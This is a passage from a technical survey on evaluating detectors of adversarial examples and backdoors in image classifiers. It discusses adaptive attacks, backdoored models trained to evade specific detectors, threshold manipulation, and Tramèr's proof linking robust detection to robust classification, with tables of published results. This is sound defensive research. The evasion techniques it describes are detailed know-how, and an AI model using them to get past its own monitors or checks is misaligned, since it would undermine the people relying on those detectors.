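| Highest class probability, PGD | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Energy, PGD | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance, PGD | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Verifier trained on attacks, PGD | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |
| Verifier trained on attacks, Carlini-Wagner style | 2.7% | 2.4% | 62.0% |

Random flagging would have caught 5%. The three unsupervised scores had AUROC values between 0.005 and 0.16, so the attacked images usually looked more normal than clean ones. The attack pushed the score as low as it could, so reversing the score would catch these images. But an attacker who expected a check for suspiciously normal inputs could stop sooner to avoid it.

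The verifier's advantage came from its training on adaptive attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far left that training out on CIFAR-10, the verifier's AUROC fell from 0.817 to 0.010. The training used a maximum-change budget, and on two of the three datasets most of the benefit disappeared when the attacker used a Euclidean budget instead. A defender with labelled attacks can therefore do much better than one without them, but only against attacks similar to the training examples.

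Many recent evaluations are easier than a test against an attacker who is trying to evade the detector. NoiSec's 2025 "adaptive" test varied only ε. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold for a 2% FPR on clean images, and in one setting it picks features using one attack and tests on another. That setting shows whether the detector generalises to an unfamiliar attack, but not how well it handles deliberate evasion.

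Some designers try to limit what an attacker can know. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) round each pixel value up or down to a nearby prime number according to a secret list of bits. They then compare the rounded image's neighbours with those of the image's ordinary features, and a support vector machine uses the differences to label the image clean or adversarial. They derive guarantees under stated assumptions and report strong results, including against adaptive attackers.

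A defence can legitimately rely on a secret key, as in cryptography, but evaluators should give the attacker everything except the key, and test separately what happens if the key leaks. Even a key that stays secret may not prevent an attack. In the dropout re-test, the attacker didn't know which units would switch off, but succeeded by finding images that worked for many random choices. This required more distortion than if the attacker had known the units.

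### When the attacker also shapes the model

A backdoor attacker can influence clean scores as well as malicious ones, because the detector often computes both with the model that the attacker helped to train. If the defender sets the threshold on clean inputs scored by the poisoned model that will be deployed, the FPR still meets its target. But the attacker can lower the TPR by changing only the clean scores, which determine the threshold.

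Suppose triggered inputs have a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker trains the model so that the standard deviation of clean scores rises from 1 to 2. The threshold for a 1% FPR rises from 2.33 to 4.65, and the TPR falls from 75% to 5%. A defender who kept the threshold from an honest model would still catch 75% of triggered inputs, but would also flag 12% of clean ones. A backdoor attacker can therefore affect the FPR if the defender reuses a threshold from another model.

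How much an attacker can adapt depends on their role in training. Someone who only contributes poisoned images can choose the trigger, the labels and the number of images. A supplier who trains the whole model can also train it to evade a particular detector, as Guo and colleagues did against SCALE-UP.

If an attack must both evade detection and achieve its goal to count as a success, the success rate is about 15% for the backdoor trained to evade DetectViT and at most 8% for those trained to evade CleanSight.

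In this field too, an attack labelled "adaptive" may not have been adapted to the detector being tested. Pal and colleagues include an "adaptive" blending attack in their comparison, but its designers built it to evade defences that look for separate clusters of poisoned images. Detecting this attack doesn't show that a detector would also work against an attacker who had trained the model to evade that detector.

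A backdoor attacker has to finish shaping the model before delivering it, so the defender can choose a detector afterwards, an advantage that is missing with adversarial examples. If the attacker didn't anticipate that detector, the backdoor won't have been designed to evade it. The attacker can still vary the trigger at test time, for instance by making it fainter. The defender loses the advantage if the same supplier updates the model after the choice of detector becomes known.

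Evaluators of backdoor detectors have no standard equivalent of the regular and inverted tests. A reasonable substitute would be to first train the evasive backdoor against a detector already known to fail, such as SCALE-UP. If the training method can't evade that detector, its failure against a new one is weak evidence that the new detector is robust.

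## Checking whether a claimed detection rate is plausible

Attacking a new detector properly takes expertise, but a reader can check some published claims with arithmetic. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that withstands every change of size ε could be used to build a classifier that withstands every change of size ε/2. If a claimed detection rate implies a classifier far more robust than the best known ones, the claim is probably wrong.

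### Robust risk, with and without rejection

Tramèr treats a classifier and its detector as one system f, which returns either a class or a rejection, written ⊥. The ordinary risk is the share of clean images for which f doesn't return the true class y, so rejecting a clean image counts as an error.

For a classifier that can't reject, the robust risk also covers every altered image x̂ within distance ε of the clean image x:

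R_adv(ε) = P[some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε has f(x̂) ≠ y]

For a system that can reject, an altered image does no harm if the system rejects it:

R_det(ε) = P[f(x) ≠ y, or some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε has f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥}]

The condition on the clean image rules out a system that rejects everything. Robust accuracy is 100% minus the robust risk. Both definitions describe the worst case, so a single accepted wrong answer within ε counts against the system, even if no known attack finds it.

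### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Suppose a system has a robust risk with rejection of β at distance ε. The theorem gives a classifier with a robust risk of at most β at distance ε/2. For an input x̂, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the system on x̂. If it returns a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects x̂, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return the class of that input.
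3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose every image is a point on a line, with a clean stop sign at 0. The system returns "stop" between −1 and 1, rejects anything else between −4 and 4, and returns "speed limit" beyond that, so it is robust for this sign at ε = 4. If an attacker moves the sign to 2, the system rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 4, finds accepted inputs only between 0 and 1, and correctly returns "stop". If the attacker moves the sign to 3, the search runs from 1 to 5 and might find a "speed limit" point, so the guarantee covers only half the original distance.

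The general proof takes an image x for which the system is robust at ε, and any x̂ within ε/2 of x:

1. If the system accepts x̂, it returns y, because x̂ is also within ε of x.
2. If the system rejects x̂, the search will find something, because the clean image x is itself within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it.
3. Any x′ that the search finds is within ε of x, by the triangle inequality: d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.
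4. The system accepts x′, and it is robust for x up to ε, so the class it returns for x′ is y.

The new classifier is therefore correct wherever the original system is robust. It is also at least as accurate on clean images, because it copies every class the system returns.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. Flipping one or two bits always produces an invalid message, so the receiver can detect up to two errors. It can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message (000 for 010). Clean images correspond to valid messages, and the attacker's change corresponds to the flipped bits.

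The search makes the classifier very slow, because nobody has an efficient way to search exactly through all the images near x̂ when the detector is a neural network. But the construction uses the trained detector unchanged and needs no extra training data.

Some limits on robust classifiers hold regardless of computing power, and these also apply to detectors. If every accurate classifier for a task has a robust risk of at least β at distance ε, then every equally accurate detector has a robust risk of at least β at distance 2ε. Tramèr's text gives the detector's distance as ε/2, but the theorem supports only 2ε.

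### From a robust classifier to a robust detector

The converse builds a detector from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector rejects an input if any point within ε/2 of it gets a different class. Suppose it accepts an altered image x̂ that gets a wrong class and is within ε of the clean image x. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of x̂, so the classifier must give it the same wrong class. That point is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier isn't robust at x, which contradicts the assumption. The proof needs a halfway point, which exists for the maximum-change and Euclidean distances if pixel values can vary continuously.

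In the converse, the detector raises a false alarm on every clean image for which the classifier isn't robust at ε/2, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

Results for certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, fit the factor of two closely. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at a maximum change of 4/255, and a certified detector from Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) reached 37% at 8/255. When the maximum change was doubled for each, the classifier reached 33% and the detector 32%.

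*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the slow search by using the margin, the gap between the classifier's top two class scores. If the scores change at a rate of at most L as the image changes, an attacker who can change the image by at most ε can't push it far past a class boundary. A successful adversarial example therefore has a margin of at most cLε, where c is a constant, and the detector flags every input with a margin that small. On a network with a known L, this catches every successful attack within the budget ε. For CIFAR-10 and a Euclidean ε of 0.3, it also flags 31.5% of clean images.

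### The arithmetic

Papers rarely report robust risk with rejection, but a reader can bound it using three more common numbers. An image can go wrong because the classifier misclassifies it when clean, because the detector flags it when clean, or because the detector misses an attack on it. Adding the three rates gives

implied robust accuracy ≥ 100% − (FPR + miss rate + ordinary error)

where the miss rate is 100% minus the TPR at the same threshold. The sum counts some images twice, so the claim may be even stronger than the result suggests. The reader then looks up the best robust classifier for the same dataset and type of distance, at half the detector's budget.

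Tramèr applies this to JTLA, the layer-by-layer detector of Raghuram and colleagues. The classifier's ordinary error on CIFAR-10 was 5%. Against an adaptive attack with a Euclidean budget of 4, the detector missed at most 19% of attacks at an FPR of at most 20%. These figures imply a robust accuracy of 100 − (5 + 19 + 20) = 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at a distance of 2.

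The attack's design may explain why JTLA looked so strong. Raghuram and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifier but only partial knowledge of the detector, withholding details such as its threshold. The attack changes an image so that fewer of its neighbours in the network's layers come from the true class and more come from the target class. It also looks for the smallest change that succeeds, so many of its images probably moved by less than 4, whereas a worst-case attacker would use the whole budget.

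The MNIST result is even harder to believe. JTLA had a miss rate of at most 5% at an FPR of at most 20%, for changes of up to 8.9, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 74%. But 8.9 is much more than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class. With changes that large, an attacker could usually turn one digit into a genuine picture of another, which a detector would have no basis for flagging.

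### Fourteen detectors, then and now

Tramèr ran the check on 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier better than any available at the time, usually by a wide margin. The margins ranged from 2 percentage points to 74, for JTLA on MNIST. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, and later re-tests broke several of the detectors.

Robust classifiers have improved since then. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled results for 186 of them from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack. The best results were:

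| Dataset | Attacker's budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | maximum change 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| ImageNet | maximum change 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The change is clearest on ImageNet. Tramèr's comparison classifier had a robust accuracy of 55% at 1/255, and the best model now has 62% at 4/255.

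The leaderboard doesn't cover most of the distances in Tramèr's survey, but it still sets limits, because a model's robust accuracy can't rise as the attacker's budget grows. The last column below applies those limits to detectors that appeared earlier:

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget, 2022 | Best leaderboard model at half the budget |
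|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTLA | CIFAR-10, Euclidean 4.0 | 56% | 10% | at most 87% |
| Kernel density with dropout | CIFAR-10, Euclidean 2.7 | 43% | 36% | at most 87% |
| Yin and colleagues' detector | CIFAR-10, Euclidean 1.7 | 90% | 66% | at most 87% |
| Mahalanobis, trained on attacks | CIFAR-10, maximum 20/255 | 81% | 59% | at most 75% |
| Li and colleagues' detector | CIFAR-10, maximum 26/255 | 80% | 44% | at most 75% |
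| Roth and colleagues' noise test | CIFAR-10, maximum 8/255 | 66% | 79% | at least 75% |
| PCA score | ImageNet, maximum 10/255 | 76% | 30% | at most 62% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, Euclidean 1.0 | 67% | 54% | no figure |

The claims for the PCA score, the Mahalanobis detector, Yin's detector and Li's detector still exceed anything on the leaderboard. The gaps are narrower, though, and for Yin's detector we can be sure of a gap of only about 3 points. The leaderboard isn't enough to judge the claims for JTLA and kernel density, because an upper limit of 87% at a distance of 2 is very loose. The true figure is probably much lower. A reader who needs a better estimate could download the best models and attack them at that distance.

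Roth's noise test passed the check in 2022 and still does, even though the attacks in the 2020 re-test evaded the detector completely. Failing the check is a reason to doubt a claim, but passing it is no evidence that the detector works.

A claimed TPR implies a more robust classifier than the leaderboard's best if it exceeds the sum of the leaderboard's best robust accuracy, the detector's FPR and the classifier's ordinary error. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5% ordinary error and a detector with a 1% FPR, that sum is about 81% for attacks of up to 16/255. For an ImageNet classifier with 20% ordinary error and a detector with the same FPR, it is about 83% at 8/255. A claim to catch 95% of worst-case attacks in either setting therefore implies a major advance in robust classification.

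A high TPR isn't suspicious in itself. Zhang and colleagues report catching 100% of attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier at a Euclidean ε of 0.1, with an FPR of 29.9%. The implied robust accuracy is at most 70.1%, because every flagged clean image counts as an error. The best leaderboard model has at least 87% at half that distance, so the claim is unsurprising. At ε = 0.5, the FPR is 93.6% and the implied accuracy is at most 6.4%. Training the classifier on adversarial examples cut that FPR to 32.2%, with a TPR of at least 99%. The implied accuracy is then at most 68%, also well within what robust classifiers achieve.

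### Where the check doesn't apply

The check needs an FPR and a miss rate at the same threshold, and an AUROC alone doesn't provide them. The section on measuring AUROC describes three invented detectors that all have an AUROC of 0.90. At their best thresholds and with 5% ordinary error, they would imply robust accuracies of 75%, 58.5% and 85%. Tramèr therefore left out papers that reported only an AUROC.

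A very high AUROC does set a rough limit. If the largest gap between TPR and FPR at any threshold is J, the area under the curve is at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2. It follows that at the best threshold

FPR + miss rate ≤ √(2(1 − AUROC))

For an AUROC of 0.90, this sum could be as high as 45%, a limit too loose to be informative. For an AUROC of 0.99, it is at most 14%, so a claim of 0.99 against worst-case attacks can be checked.

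The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't obey it. If an attacker changes a 100-pixel patch in one corner and then another in the opposite corner, the combined change isn't a 200-pixel patch, because the two patches aren't adjacent.

The check does not apply to most backdoor results, for a different reason. They concern one planted pattern or a family of patterns, not every change within some distance, so a high TPR on triggered images implies nothing about robust classification. A jailbreak detector's results usually have no ε to halve because they are not limited to a number of edits, although text does have true distances, such as the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced.

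The comparison with existing classifiers assumes that a slow robust classifier is about as hard to obtain as a fast one. Tramèr gives some evidence for this. Researchers proved that, for one artificial task, more robustness requires more data, however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained on adversarial examples can reach 100% robust accuracy on their training images, so a lack of computing power doesn't seem to explain their lower robust accuracy on new images.

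Some theoretical evidence also supports the other side. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, prove under cryptographic assumptions that extra computation after seeing the input can make a defence strictly stronger than any fixed model published in advance. Tramèr's slow classifier also does its extra computation after seeing the input. But the proof concerns specially constructed tasks in which each input can have many valid answers, so it doesn't show that extra computation would help on CIFAR-10. A detector that fails the check could in principle work as claimed, but its designers would also have made a remarkable discovery about classification.

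The check applies only to claims about every possible change within the budget. Tramèr treats results on fixed attacks as estimates of the worst case, which is fair when a paper presents its detector as robust. The feature squeezing paper didn't present its detector that way, and its reported rate may well hold against attackers who don't know about the detector.
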